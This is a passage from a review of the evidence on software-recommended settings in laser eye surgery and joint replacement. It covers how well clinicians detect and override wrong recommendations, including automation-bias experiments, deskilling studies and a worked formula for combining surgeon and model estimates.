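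In Nantong, the comparison formula was nearly the same as the Beijing rule, which came from another surgeon's cases. The share within 0.50 D was 89% in both groups, and errors varied slightly more with VISULYZE (standard deviation 0.40 D against 0.34 D). The paper still claims "superior" predictability for VISULYZE, based on a closer correlation between attempted and achieved corrections.

The Nantong patients' eyesight did differ, with all the VISULYZE eyes reaching 20/20 without glasses, compared with 72% of the others. This is probably because the comparison group ended up slightly short-sighted, at −0.16 D on average, and the VISULYZE group slightly far-sighted, at +0.05 D. Young people can compensate for a little far-sightedness by focusing, but not for short sight, and the 0.50 D test does not distinguish between the two.

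The Nantong groups also differed in coma, a distortion that can result from an off-centre treatment. It was half as large in the VISULYZE group (0.38 against 0.76). This difference is harder to credit to the software because, as the authors acknowledge, VISULYZE does not control how the surgeon centres the laser. If the groups differed in something the software could not affect, they may also have differed in other ways that improved the results.

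A more basic problem is that the Jakarta accuracy percentages probably describe only the patients who came back a month after surgery. After the first VISULYZE period, Siregar and colleagues added OcuLign, a tool that corrects for rotation of the eye. With OcuLign alone, 95.5% of eyes came within 0.50 D, but with OcuLign and VISULYZE together only 81.0% did. The combined group had 212 eyes, and no whole number of eyes out of 212 gives 81.0%. Three other percentages reported for that group are also impossible with 212 eyes, but all four are possible with 21 eyes or a multiple of 21. For most outcomes, the team's adjusted analysis used 194 of the study's 1,264 eyes, and it found no independent effect of the treatment group (p = 0.858).

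A table in the same paper shows that 4.3% of eyes in the VISULYZE group lost two or more lines on the eye chart even with glasses, while no eye in the other groups did. The paper does not discuss this. The figure could represent one eye out of 23 or about 18 out of 425, and a surgeon deciding whether to use the software would want to know which.

The best results also deserve some suspicion. Luft and colleagues argued that nomograms can bring at most about 90% of eyes within 0.50 D of target, because the prescription itself is so uncertain. The Chengdu and Wuhan studies both reported far higher percentages. Patient selection may explain part of the difference, since the Chengdu study excluded eyes with more than 2.00 D of astigmatism or with surgical complications.

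The way staff measured the eyes may explain more. Among Wuhan's VISULYZE patients with lower astigmatism, at least three-quarters of the eyes had exactly zero astigmatism left, which is surprisingly uniform for such an uncertain measurement. An examiner finds a prescription by asking the patient which lens looks clearer, so expectations can influence the answer. Neither paper's methods mention whether examiners were kept from knowing the patient's group. The outcome charts in both papers were also made with VISULYZE.

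### Why averages mislead an overseer

A patient who is 0.25 D off target will probably not notice, but one who is 2.00 D off will need glasses again or a second operation. Suppose one system leaves all of 100 eyes 0.30 D off target, and another leaves 98 eyes 0.25 D off and two eyes 2.00 D off. The second system has the lower average error, 0.285 D, even though it is the only one that leaves any patient needing glasses or another operation.

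Averages that keep the plus and minus signs reveal even less about individual eyes, because overcorrections and undercorrections cancel out. Among the Wuhan patients with lower astigmatism, the comparison group averaged 0.00 D, but individual eyes ranged from −0.63 to +0.88 D. The VISULYZE group averaged +0.08 D, with a range of −0.13 to +0.50 D. The paper's conclusion that the VISULYZE results were better is right, but its supporting test compares the averages, and the comparison group's average was closer to zero. Curcă and colleagues describe a 2025 study of 1,025 eyes in which machine-learning models recommended an average of −0.92 D, compared with −0.93 D in practice. The averages could match this closely even if the models were badly wrong about many individual eyes.

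The same problem affects other surgical software. Reinke, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Current validation practice undermines surgical AI development*, studied programs that analyse video of operations. In one example, a program that outlines surgical instruments had a good average score over a whole operation but did much worse in the two most important and complex phases.

Small studies also provide little evidence about rare errors. In the Wuhan study, none of 99 eyes missed by more than 0.50 D, but the true rate of such misses could still be about 3%. A clinic would need about 3,000 eyes in a row without a miss of more than 1.00 D to show, with the usual 95% confidence, that such misses occur in fewer than one eye in 1,000. It would need even more if it counted both eyes of each patient, because a patient's two eyes tend to heal alike and are not independent tests.

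A surgeon checking a recommendation can do little about a typical error of 0.20 D, which is smaller than the clinic's measurement increments. The check is worthwhile because it can stop the occasional setting that is far wrong. To catch those settings, the surgeon needs to know how often large errors occur, in which patients (covered in a later section), and whether the software gives any warning.

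Zhai and colleagues tested such a warning in a retrospective study of 1,253 eyes treated with SMILE, published in 2026 and summarised by Curcă and colleagues. Their best model was a random forest, which averages many decision trees. The summary reports 92.3% of eyes within 0.50 D and 99.4% within 1.00 D. The model identified 83.1% of the eyes with suboptimal results and correctly cleared 92.7% of the rest. The summary does not mention a comparison with a written rule.

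Together with the model's overall accuracy of 91.2%, those figures imply that about 16% of the eyes counted as suboptimal. In 1,000 similar eyes, the model would correctly flag about 130 of the 156 poor results, miss 26, and wrongly flag about 60 other eyes. About two in three warnings would be correct, so a surgeon could use them, but the absence of a warning would not prove that the setting is safe.

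### Knees: a good average and some large misses

The same difference between average and large errors appears in knee replacement. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model for target gap*, tested a planning model on 209 robot-assisted operations at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. When a surgeon cuts the ends of the thigh bone and shin bone, the space left between them, called the gap, has to fit the implant. The knee is tight if the gap is too small and loose if it is too large. The surgeon looks at four gaps, on the inner and outer sides of the knee with the leg straight and again with it bent.

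The team trained the model on 375 earlier operations at the same hospital. For each new knee, the model used 17 inputs (13 from the initial plan, including its gaps, plus the four target gaps) to recommend cutting depths and implant angles. The researchers calculated the resulting gaps by entering these recommendations into the Mako surgical robot's planning software, rather than measuring gaps in patients.

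The initial plan's gaps were 2.0 mm from the target on average, and the model's were 1.0 mm from it. The share of gaps within 1 mm rose from 49.4% to 77.6%. Each knee has four gaps, and only 43.1% of knees had all four within 1 mm, up from 11.0%. This share is lower mostly because all four gaps must meet the limit. If they varied independently, 36% of knees (0.776⁴) would do so. In a typical knee, the worst gap was 1.8 mm from the target.

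In 34 knees (16.3%), at least one gap was more than 2 mm off, and in two knees all four were. The errors ranged from 7 mm too tight to 5 mm too loose, but they averaged only −0.14 mm because the positive and negative errors nearly cancelled. Five plans included a negative cutting depth, which is physically impossible. The researchers checked only the cutting depths, not the alignment, so a plan could get all four gaps right and still tilt the implant badly.

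The headline result also compares the model with a weak baseline, the initial plan, which surgeons normally adjust. Halving that plan's error therefore does not show that the model plans better than a surgeon. The model's gaps differed from those in the surgeons' final plans by 0.86 mm on average, a measure of its agreement with surgeons.

The test was narrow in other ways too. The target was 18 mm for 98% of the gaps, so the study cannot show how well the model would do with targets chosen for individual patients. The team also excluded 23 of the 237 operations it screened because severe deformity had prevented the standard robotic procedure. These knees are probably among the hardest to plan for.

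The robot's software calculates the gaps before anyone cuts bone, so a surgeon could see a 7 mm error on the screen, whereas an error in a laser setting may become clear only months later. Hu and colleagues report that the surgeons' final plans brought 45 of the model's 55 worst gaps back within 2 mm of the target. But the study was retrospective, and the surgeons had presumably made those plans without seeing the model's. Better plans were therefore available for most of these gaps, but the study does not show that a surgeon who started from the model's plan would have found them.

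No study has established how large the software's gap error must be before it matters to a patient. Hu and colleagues chose 1 mm as a practical limit and concluded that a surgeon should supervise the model.

### Hips: matching the implant the surgeon chose

For hip replacement, the main question has been whether software can predict the right implant size. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning for total hip* (Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight studies with 1,371 patients. The odds of predicting the exact size were 3.85 times higher with AI planning than with traditional planning for the cup, which fits into the pelvis, and 3.28 times higher for the stem, which fits into the thigh bone. For example, if traditional planning predicted the right cup size 40% of the time, AI planning would do so about 72% of the time. Results varied widely, with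 the exact cup size predicted in 54% of cases in one study and 84% in another.

The AI systems worked from three-dimensional CT scans, while the traditional planners used flat X-rays. The eight studies therefore cannot separate the benefit of the software from that of better images. Researchers would need to compare the software with a surgeon planning from the same CT scan. All eight studies came from China, and none was randomised.

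These studies usually treat the size the surgeon implanted as the right one, so their results measure agreement with surgeons. A surgeon who has seen the software's plan may well try that size first and keep it if it fits, which makes the prediction partly self-fulfilling.

*Three-dimensional and artificial intelligence-assisted preoperative templating in total hip arthroplasty*, a 2026 review, reports that three-dimensional planning led to fewer predictions that were more than two sizes out. It also associates AI planning with less blood loss, shorter operations and smaller differences in leg length. The review suggests smaller gains for knee replacements, because two-dimensional templates already predict the thigh-bone implant to within one size about 96% of the time.

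### Do patients do better?

Higher technical accuracy does not always help patients. Reinke and colleagues give the example of software that highlights polyps during bowel examinations. The software had raised detection scores in earlier tests, but in a randomised trial in community practice it did not help doctors find more of the growths that matter. It also increased irrelevant findings and lengthened the procedure.

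The benefit to patients differed between the two laser studies. In Chengdu, 99% of eyes in both groups reached 20/20 without glasses, so the extra accuracy made no difference on that test. In Wuhan, 87% of VISULYZE eyes reached the stricter standard of 20/16, compared with 73% of the others. The Wuhan team acknowledge that they did not ask patients about the quality of their vision. Both studies also followed patients for only three months, which is too short to show whether better settings reduce the number of second operations.

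Evidence from joint replacement is more limited. *Artificial intelligence-assisted three-dimensional preoperative planning with patient-specific cutting guides versus conventional planning* (2026) measured pain, stiffness and function with a questionnaire on which lower scores are better. After six months, the median score was 15 with AI planning and 17 without it. But the study was not randomised and had only 11 patients in each group. The AI group also had custom-made cutting guides, which may have caused any difference. Min, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared two groups of 24 patients in *Comparison of traditional template measurements and artificial intelligence preoperative planning in total knee replacement*.

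*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* (Yapıcı, 2026) shows how common these limits are. Yapıcı could confirm an observed benefit to patients or clinic operations in only eight of 172 core publications on AI in joint replacement. Only five addressed the model's uncertainty or patients unlike those in its training data, which is where large errors are most likely. Among 150 publications about a system that outsiders could in principle test, 27 reported a strict test of the unchanged model on outside data, and 12 of those concerned a single commercial planning program.

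No randomised trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare data-driven settings with a written rule in SMILE or in hip or knee replacement. *Enhancing gait therapy with artificial intelligence*, a 2026 editorial, describes a review that found a lack of high-quality randomised studies of AI planning for hip cups. A trial of a few hundred patients could settle whether the average result improves, but a much bigger one would be needed to tell whether large errors become less common. If 2% of eyes now miss the target by more than 1.00 D, a trial would need about 2,300 eyes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1%.

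## Do clinicians notice and change wrong recommendations?

Clinicians often change what software recommends. In the experiment closest to surgical planning, which took place in simulated intensive care, they stopped about five in six dangerous recommendations but also more than a quarter of the safe ones. Surgical studies usually count how often surgeons changed a plan but don't establish whether the plan was wrong.

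### How often surgeons change a plan

Surgeons change most of the default knee plans that a manufacturer's fixed rules produce. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study by Okada's team in which surgeons changed the plan in 91.1% of 45 cases, and one by Pietsch's team in which the corrections took eight minutes on average. Schotanus and colleagues found that corrected plans predicted the implant size used in surgery more than 90% of the time, compared with about 80% for unchanged defaults. Many of the changes were therefore probably improvements, but the surgeons who corrected the plans presumably also chose the implants, which may partly explain the closer match.

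Lambrechts and colleagues tested whether software could learn these corrections. They collected the default plan and the surgeon's approved plan for 5,409 knee replacements, performed by 39 surgeons from 38 hospitals in 2019 and 2020. Because surgeons disagree about how to align a knee, the team built separate models for each surgeon, using 70% of that surgeon's cases for training and 30% for testing. The models used up to 149 inputs, including landmarks on the bones, the fit of the default implant and the default plan's settings, to predict the 14 settings the surgeon would approve.

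The team counted corrections in steps of half a millimetre, half a degree or one implant size, so moving a cut by 2 mm counts as four corrections. On average, the default plan was 7.13 corrections away from the approved plan, and the learned plan was 3.76 away. The learned plan also had the right thigh-bone implant size in 82.2% of cases, compared with 68.4% for the default plan, and the right shin-bone implant size in 85.0%, compared with 73.1%.

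The paper reports a 39.7% improvement, but a fall from 7.13 to 3.76 is 47%. The team probably calculated a percentage for each surgeon and then averaged them. The paper does not explain its calculation, but the standard deviation it gives, 22.9%, looks like a spread between surgeons. Surgeons who made more corrections also tended to improve more, which would pull the mean of the percentages below 47%. For example, if one surgeon's corrections fall from 10 to 5 and another's stay at 2, the average falls by 42%, from 6 to 3.5, but the mean of the two surgeons' improvements (50% and zero) is only 25%.

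No surgeon in this study edited a learned plan. The researchers calculated the corrections by comparing each learned plan with one the surgeon had already approved. The surgeons had reached those approved plans by starting from the default, so if the default influenced them, the comparison is slightly biased against the learned plan. Surgeons who started from the learned plan might likewise leave more of it unchanged, which would reduce the number of corrections whether or not the plan was good. Lambrechts, who led the work, was employed by Materialise, which makes planning software and surgical guides and has a commercial interest in plans that need less editing.

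By contrast, the surgeon in one hip replacement series changed none of the software's plans before surgery. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 95 hip replacements by this senior surgeon in Ningde, China. A program called AIJOINT planned each operation from a CT scan, and the surgeon reviewed every plan.

The surgeon departed from many of the planned sizes during surgery. Across the study's two patient groups, the implanted cup matched the planned size exactly in 59 of the 95 hips, and the stem did in 61. In 15 hips the cup was at least two sizes off the plan. The surgeon was evidently willing to override the software once the bone was exposed and the fit could be tested. A hospital that logged only on-screen changes would have recorded no overrides.

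Reviewing a plan can also be useful when it leads to no edits. For one 70-year-old woman, the plan showed that even the smallest stem was too big for her thigh bone. The surgeon left the plan unchanged, made preparations to cut and reconstruct the bone, and then implanted the planned sizes.

### What an override rate leaves out

An override rate alone doesn't show whether surgeons catch wrong recommendations. A rate of 91% could mean that surgeons are correcting poor plans or imposing their habits on adequate ones, and a rate of zero could result from excellent plans or inattentive review. Some changes are due only to inconsistency. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a test in which five surgeons planned the same 40 knees repeatedly, and each surgeon's own plans agreed only moderately on two settings and poorly on three. Surgeons like these would probably make some changes even to their own plans.

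A surgeon's override rate alone doesn't show whether they catch wrong recommendations. Suppose software produces 100 plans, of which 10 are seriously wrong. A surgeon who changes only those 10 has the same 10% override rate as one who changes 10 good plans and accepts all the wrong ones. To tell them apart, a hospital needs to know what share of wrong recommendations each surgeon changes, and what share of right ones. Hospitals can rarely calculate either from routine records, because nobody has established which recommendations were wrong. Experimenters can calculate both if they plant the errors, because they then know which recommendations are wrong.

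### Doses in intensive care

The closest experiments concern drug doses in intensive care. They test how doctors respond when software recommends a number for a patient and no rule gives the correct answer. The difference from surgery matters because a doctor can adjust an infusion within the hour, but a surgeon cannot restore bone after removing it. A group at Imperial College London ran the experiments using cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that tightens the blood vessels to raise blood pressure.

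Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, showed 86 intensive-care doctors 16 patient cases each on a computer. Each case came with no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, doses from a program called AI Clinician, or the program's doses with a chart of the inputs that had influenced it most. Seeing the program's doses shifted the doctors' fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour from those written for the same patients without advice. With the chart added, the shift was 85 ml, so the explanation made no real difference. Years of experience had little or no effect on how closely doctors followed the program, and those who rated the charts as useful did not follow it more closely.

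The experiment measured how much the advice influenced doctors. It could not test whether they catch bad advice, because nobody knows the best doses for these patients.

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, tested whether doctors notice and change wrong recommendations. They put 38 doctors, one at a time, into a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients, the doctor assessed the patient, prescribed doses, saw a recommendation and then prescribed again. The researchers had invented the recommendations, and each doctor saw four safe ones and two dangerous ones. One dangerous recommendation was a steep increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves whose blood pressure was already high.

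The doctors changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%) after seeing the advice. The researchers also asked whether they would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the dangerous recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The abstract reports that clinicians rejected 92% of the dangerous ones, but that figure includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion instead of stopping the dose. A senior colleague would probably have stopped those doses, if one was available in time.

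Doctors may catch fewer than 83% of ordinary errors, because the researchers chose extreme doses, put the doctors under no time pressure, and told them that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on patients. The doctors still did not catch about 13 of the 76 dangerous recommendations.

Dangerous advice was also much more common in the study than it should be in a working system. If only one recommendation in 100 were dangerous and doctors behaved as they did in the study, they would override about eight of the 10 dangerous recommendations in every 1,000, and about 287 of the 990 safe ones. Roughly 97% of their overrides would be of safe advice. A hospital manager reading the log might conclude that the doctors were obstructive, although they had caught most of the dangerous doses.

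Doctors can also reject a recommendation and still be influenced by it. Festor and colleagues measured this with a simple ratio:

influence = (final dose − first dose) ÷ (recommended dose − first dose)

Influence is how far a doctor moves towards the advice, divided by the gap between the doctor's first choice and the advice. A doctor who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it completely scores 1. The same ratio can be used for a surgical setting. If a surgeon plans to enter −6.60 D, sees a recommendation of −6.20 D and settles on −6.50 D, the influence is 0.10 ÷ 0.40, or 0.25. The records would show an override, even though the recommendation moved the setting by 0.10 D. In the simulation, influence did not differ significantly between safe and dangerous advice. The dangerous doses were often far from what the doctors had first prescribed, so moving even a small part of the way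 towards them could matter.

Senior doctors, those with at least five years in intensive care, stopped 83% of the dangerous recommendations and junior doctors stopped 79%, a gap that could easily be due to chance. But the junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for the senior doctors. If those requests count as catching the error, the junior doctors caught 94% and the senior doctors 91%. In half of the dangerous trials, the nurse followed a script that urged the doctor to accept the advice. Only two doctors gave in to this pressure, and both were junior.

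The advice came with four explanations on the same screen, including the predicted change in the patient's risk of death and the past cases that had most influenced the system. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports where 19 of the same 38 doctors looked. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was dangerous and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra looks went to the recommended dose. They looked at each explanation 94 times with dangerous advice and 75 times with safe advice, a difference too small for a study of this size to distinguish from chance. They also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after dangerous advice, so they showed little sign of investigating what had gone wrong.

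This was a hard test for the explanations because the researchers showed the same four explanations for a given patient whether the advice was safe or dangerous. Explanations that changed with the error might have helped more. Still, the result suggests that adding a chart of important inputs, like the SHAP arrows described earlier, will not by itself make surgeons notice a bad recommendation.

### Experiments with surgeons

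The available experiments with surgeons involve tasks less like choosing a setting. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated the answers that five large language models gave to 15 complex heart-surgery scenarios. The surgeons then saw reference answers written by experts and could revise their ratings. They withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and added it in 2.59%, so their initial mistakes were mostly approvals of answers that sounded plausible.

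Those percentages are shares of all the ratings, so they do not show how many of the wrong answers the surgeons accepted. Judging a written argument also differs from judging a lens power. Surgeons can miss a mistake in a fluent paragraph that would be obvious in a number, but they can also notice faulty reasoning in the text, which a number alone does not include.

Seeing a model's prediction does not always make surgeons more likely to agree with it. In *User perceptions of machine learning models as decision support*, Bräuner, Bruun and colleagues (2026) asked cancer teams at four hospitals, comprising 28 clinicians of whom 19 were colorectal surgeons, to discuss 24 past patients. The teams placed each patient in one of four bands by their risk of dying within a year of surgery, and in half of the discussions they could see the band a model had predicted. The paper's patient-by-patient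 table shows that the teams disagreed with the model in 12 of 48 decisions when they could see its prediction and in 7 of 48 when they could not.

That difference may be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that the surgeons deferred to the model. Most of the disagreements concerned patients in the two higher-risk bands. The researchers had not planted any wrong advice, so surgeons who disagreed with the model could have been exercising good judgement or missing a valid warning. In interviews, the clinicians insisted on being free to overrule the model when they saw something it had not captured.

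### When wrong advice misleads experts

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, it can lead people to act on wrong advice or overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery*, a white paper from the Society of American Gastrointestinal and Endoscopic Surgeons (SAGES), lists it among the risks of using AI in operations. Most measurements of automation bias come from diagnosis, where researchers can know the right answer.

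*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the best-known example, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to score mammograms for signs of cancer, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct scores fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The drop may not be as large in practice, because wrong suggestions were far more frequent than in real clinics and no patient's care depended on the answers.

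Experience protected the radiologists from wrong advice more clearly than it did the intensive-care doctors. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a 2026 review, also found that experts were less likely to follow such advice. An experienced radiologist has seen thousands of mammograms and later learned which ones showed cancer. Doctors who choose sepsis doses rarely get such clear feedback, and knee surgeons may not either, because they have no agreed target for alignment.

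Sánchez also describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Laser and lens programs that warn about risky eyes could have the same effect, by reassuring surgeons about risky eyes that the programs fail to flag.

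Doctors trained in AI can still be misled by wrong recommendations. In another trial in the review, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six cases with a language model. Those who received suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered ones. Since every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the course reduced the harm.

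*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors could learn from results which recommendations to distrust. The doctors treated fictitious patients, some of whom an AI system had wrongly labelled as highly sensitive to a medicine and others as barely sensitive. They saw the result of each treatment, which was enough to show that both groups responded equally, but they struggled to learn this. A laser surgeon would probably find it harder still, because each result arrives months after the operation and also depends on healing and measurement error.

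Clinicians may also leave a wrong recommendation unchanged because correcting it takes time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and corrected fewer of its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Editing a knee plan takes about eight minutes, so a surgeon with a full list of operations has a practical reason to accept a plan that looks nearly right. Designers can make wrong settings easier to notice and change, as the next section explains.

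### Mistakes the clinician would have made anyway

When a clinician and the software give the same wrong answer, the software may not have caused the mistake, because some cases are difficult for both. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared consultations in which doctors could see the program's suggestions with consultations in which it only ran in the background. When the program suggested a wrong diagnosis, doctors gave the same diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if they could see the suggestion and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if they could not. The difference of about 16 percentage points is the best estimate of the advice's effect, but it could be due to chance.

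In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and the pathologist gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of them (78%). Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it, because in 81 of them the pathologist was also wrong without the AI. In the other 12, the pathologist was right without the AI and wrong with it.

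After seeing wrong advice, the pathologists abandoned at least 31% of their correct diagnoses. They were wrong unaided in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they were right in at most 39, and they lost 12 of those. Dividing the 12 by all 120 wrong predictions gives only 10%, which understates the problem because it includes readings where they had no correct diagnosis to lose. A few of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two readings, but a surgical study should use the same comparison and measure how often surgeons abandon a good setting of their own after seeing a bad one.

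Results also depend on who takes part in the experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their own work. Surgeons planning operations for their own patients are closer to those experts, so the highest reported rates probably overstate how often surgeons would accept a bad setting.

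Results vary widely across studies of health workers. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they reported trusting them less. The paper cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI, but more on its correct advice than on its incorrect advice.

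### The cost of rejecting good advice

Clinicians already reject good advice from software, which also harms patients, so warnings about automation bias don't mean they should resist software more often. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases among pathologists. The pathologists were generally reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first view, whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

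In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, ear specialists and trainees made 1,300 diagnoses from images and at first disagreed with the AI in 499 of them. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the 395 cases where they accepted the AI's answer, but in only 31.7% of the 104 where they rejected it. Even the professors, who rejected its answer most often, were right in just 11 of their 26 rejections. Over the whole study, the clinicians corrected 384 initial mistakes after seeing the AI's answer and changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones.

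Clinicians in that study would have done better to defer to the AI more often, because it was usually right when they disagreed with it. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* covers Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer of the gullet. Examiners disregarded correct AI advice and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Experts were more likely than non-experts to abandon a correct first diagnosis even though the AI agreed with it.

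Rejecting good recommendations could also worsen results in laser eye surgery. In the Tianjin comparison described earlier, 93% of eyes treated at the model's settings finished within 0.50 D of target, compared with 83% of those treated at the surgeons' settings. By a rough estimate, if surgeons rejected the model's recommendation at random in 29% of eyes, the rate at which the intensive-care doctors stopped safe advice, and used their own settings instead, the share within 0.50 D would fall from 93% to about 90%. That is three fewer good results in every 100 eyes, assuming the model caused the difference between the two groups in Tianjin.

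Accepting a wrong recommendation usually causes a larger error than rejecting a sound one. A surgeon who enters −6.60 D instead of a sound recommendation of −6.35 D will probably leave the patient a quarter of a dioptre off target, whereas accepting a recommendation based on a mistyped prescription could leave the patient several dioptres off. Surgeons therefore lose little by accepting a recommendation that differs slightly from their own figure, even if they cannot explain the difference. Clinicians may also follow or ignore advice because they fear being sued, whether or not the advice is good.

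### Does routine use weaken skill?

Surgeons need some idea of what the setting should have been to recognise a bad recommendation. Those who rarely choose settings themselves may gradually lose that sense, and trainees may never acquire it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, a 2026 commentary, argues that even experienced surgeons could become less vigilant in this way, but it offers no measurements. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* sensibly proposes testing whether trainees still perform well once the guidance is removed.

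Some colonoscopy software highlights possible polyps on the screen. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced such software. In the three months before its introduction, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the software. The fall is large enough to matter to patients, but the study was not randomised, and changes in the patients or the season could explain part of the fall.

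A larger trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of the software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the software. Their rate was 36.3% after it was taken away, but once the team accounted for which doctor did each examination, the odds of finding a polyp were practically the same as at the start.

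Both studies may be right. Budzyń's team tested doctors without the software while they were still using it for other patients, whereas Pedersen's team tested doctors after it was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors have to work without the software again. In that case, the risk would be greatest when planning software fails during routine use, because the surgeon would have no time to get back into practice.

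The Norwegian result also does not rule out a modest lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. Three of the six had lower detection rates at the end than at the start, and three had higher rates. Some of the less experienced doctors performed very few examinations in the final phase, one of them only 14, so the trial provides little evidence about their individual performance.

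## When should a clinician override, and how should the system support it?

A clinician should override the software when they know something relevant that it was not given, when it is using a wrong measurement, or when the case falls outside the range of its training data. A feeling that the recommended number is slightly too high or low is seldom a good reason to override, because that feeling usually comes from the same measurements the software used.

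### What a general impression is worth

Suppose a surgeon and a model each estimate the right setting for an eye. Statisticians have a standard way of combining two such estimates, which *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, traces to Bates and Granger in 1969. If w is the share of the weight given to the model, then:

combined setting = w × model's setting + (1 − w) × surgeon's setting

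Let a be the standard deviation of the model's errors and b that of the surgeon's. Let r be the correlation between them, which is 0 if the two sets of errors are unrelated and 1 if they rise and fall in step. Provided that neither estimate is consistently too high or too low, the variance of the combined error is:

w²a² + (1 − w)²b² + 2w(1 − w)rab

This is smallest when:

w = (b² − rab) ÷ (a² + b² − 2rab)

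Suppose a model has a typical error of 0.35 D, a surgeon has one of 0.40 D, and their errors have a correlation of 0.8. The best weight on the model is then 0.048 ÷ 0.0585, or about 82%. The combined error is 0.347 D, barely better than the model's 0.35 D. If the errors follow a bell curve, about three more eyes in 1,000 would finish within 0.50 D of target than with the model alone.

If this surgeon wants −6.60 D and the model's recommendation is −6.35 D, the best weighted average is about −6.40 D. Splitting the difference would give an error of 0.356 D, slightly worse than accepting the model's figure.

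The surgeon's opinion adds so little here because the surgeon's errors are correlated with the model's. If their errors were uncorrelated, combining the two would give an error of 0.263 D. At a correlation of 0.875, the surgeon's opinion would add nothing. *Forecast combinations* notes that forecasts rarely err in opposite directions, because forecasters tend to rely on overlapping information.

A correlation of 0.8 between the errors of two lens formulas is realistic. Che, Seong and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of the refractive prediction errors of artificial intelligence formula*, recalculated the predictions for 87 unusually short eyes. The machine-learning calculator Hill-RBF had an average error of 0.353 D. Averaging its prediction with that of SRK/T, a later relative of the SRK formula, gave 0.351 D. The standard deviations imply that the two formulas' errors had a correlation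 of about 0.8. For Hill-RBF and another older formula, Haigis, the implied correlation is about 0.94, and averaging those two gave 0.369 D, worse than Hill-RBF alone. A surgeon's errors may be less correlated with a model's than two formulas' errors are with each other, so a clinic would have to estimate the correlation from its own cases.

Surgeons can also tell little from the usual measurements about which predictions will fail. In *Comparison of Intraocular Lens Formulas in Patients With Postoperative Refractive Surprise*, 88 of 440 eyes missed the target by more than 0.50 D. Those eyes had more astigmatism than the others, but their length, corneal power and front-chamber depth were similar.

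The formula covers ordinary disagreement between surgeon and model, and it also shows when a gap is too large to be ordinary. With the illustrative figures, the gap has a standard deviation of 0.24 D, so it should exceed 0.50 D in about four eyes in 100 and 0.75 D in about one in 500. A gap of 1.00 D therefore probably means that someone has made a mistake, such as mistyping the prescription. The surgeon should look for it before choosing either setting, because averaging a correct setting with a badly wrong one would still give a wrong setting.

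### What the software never received

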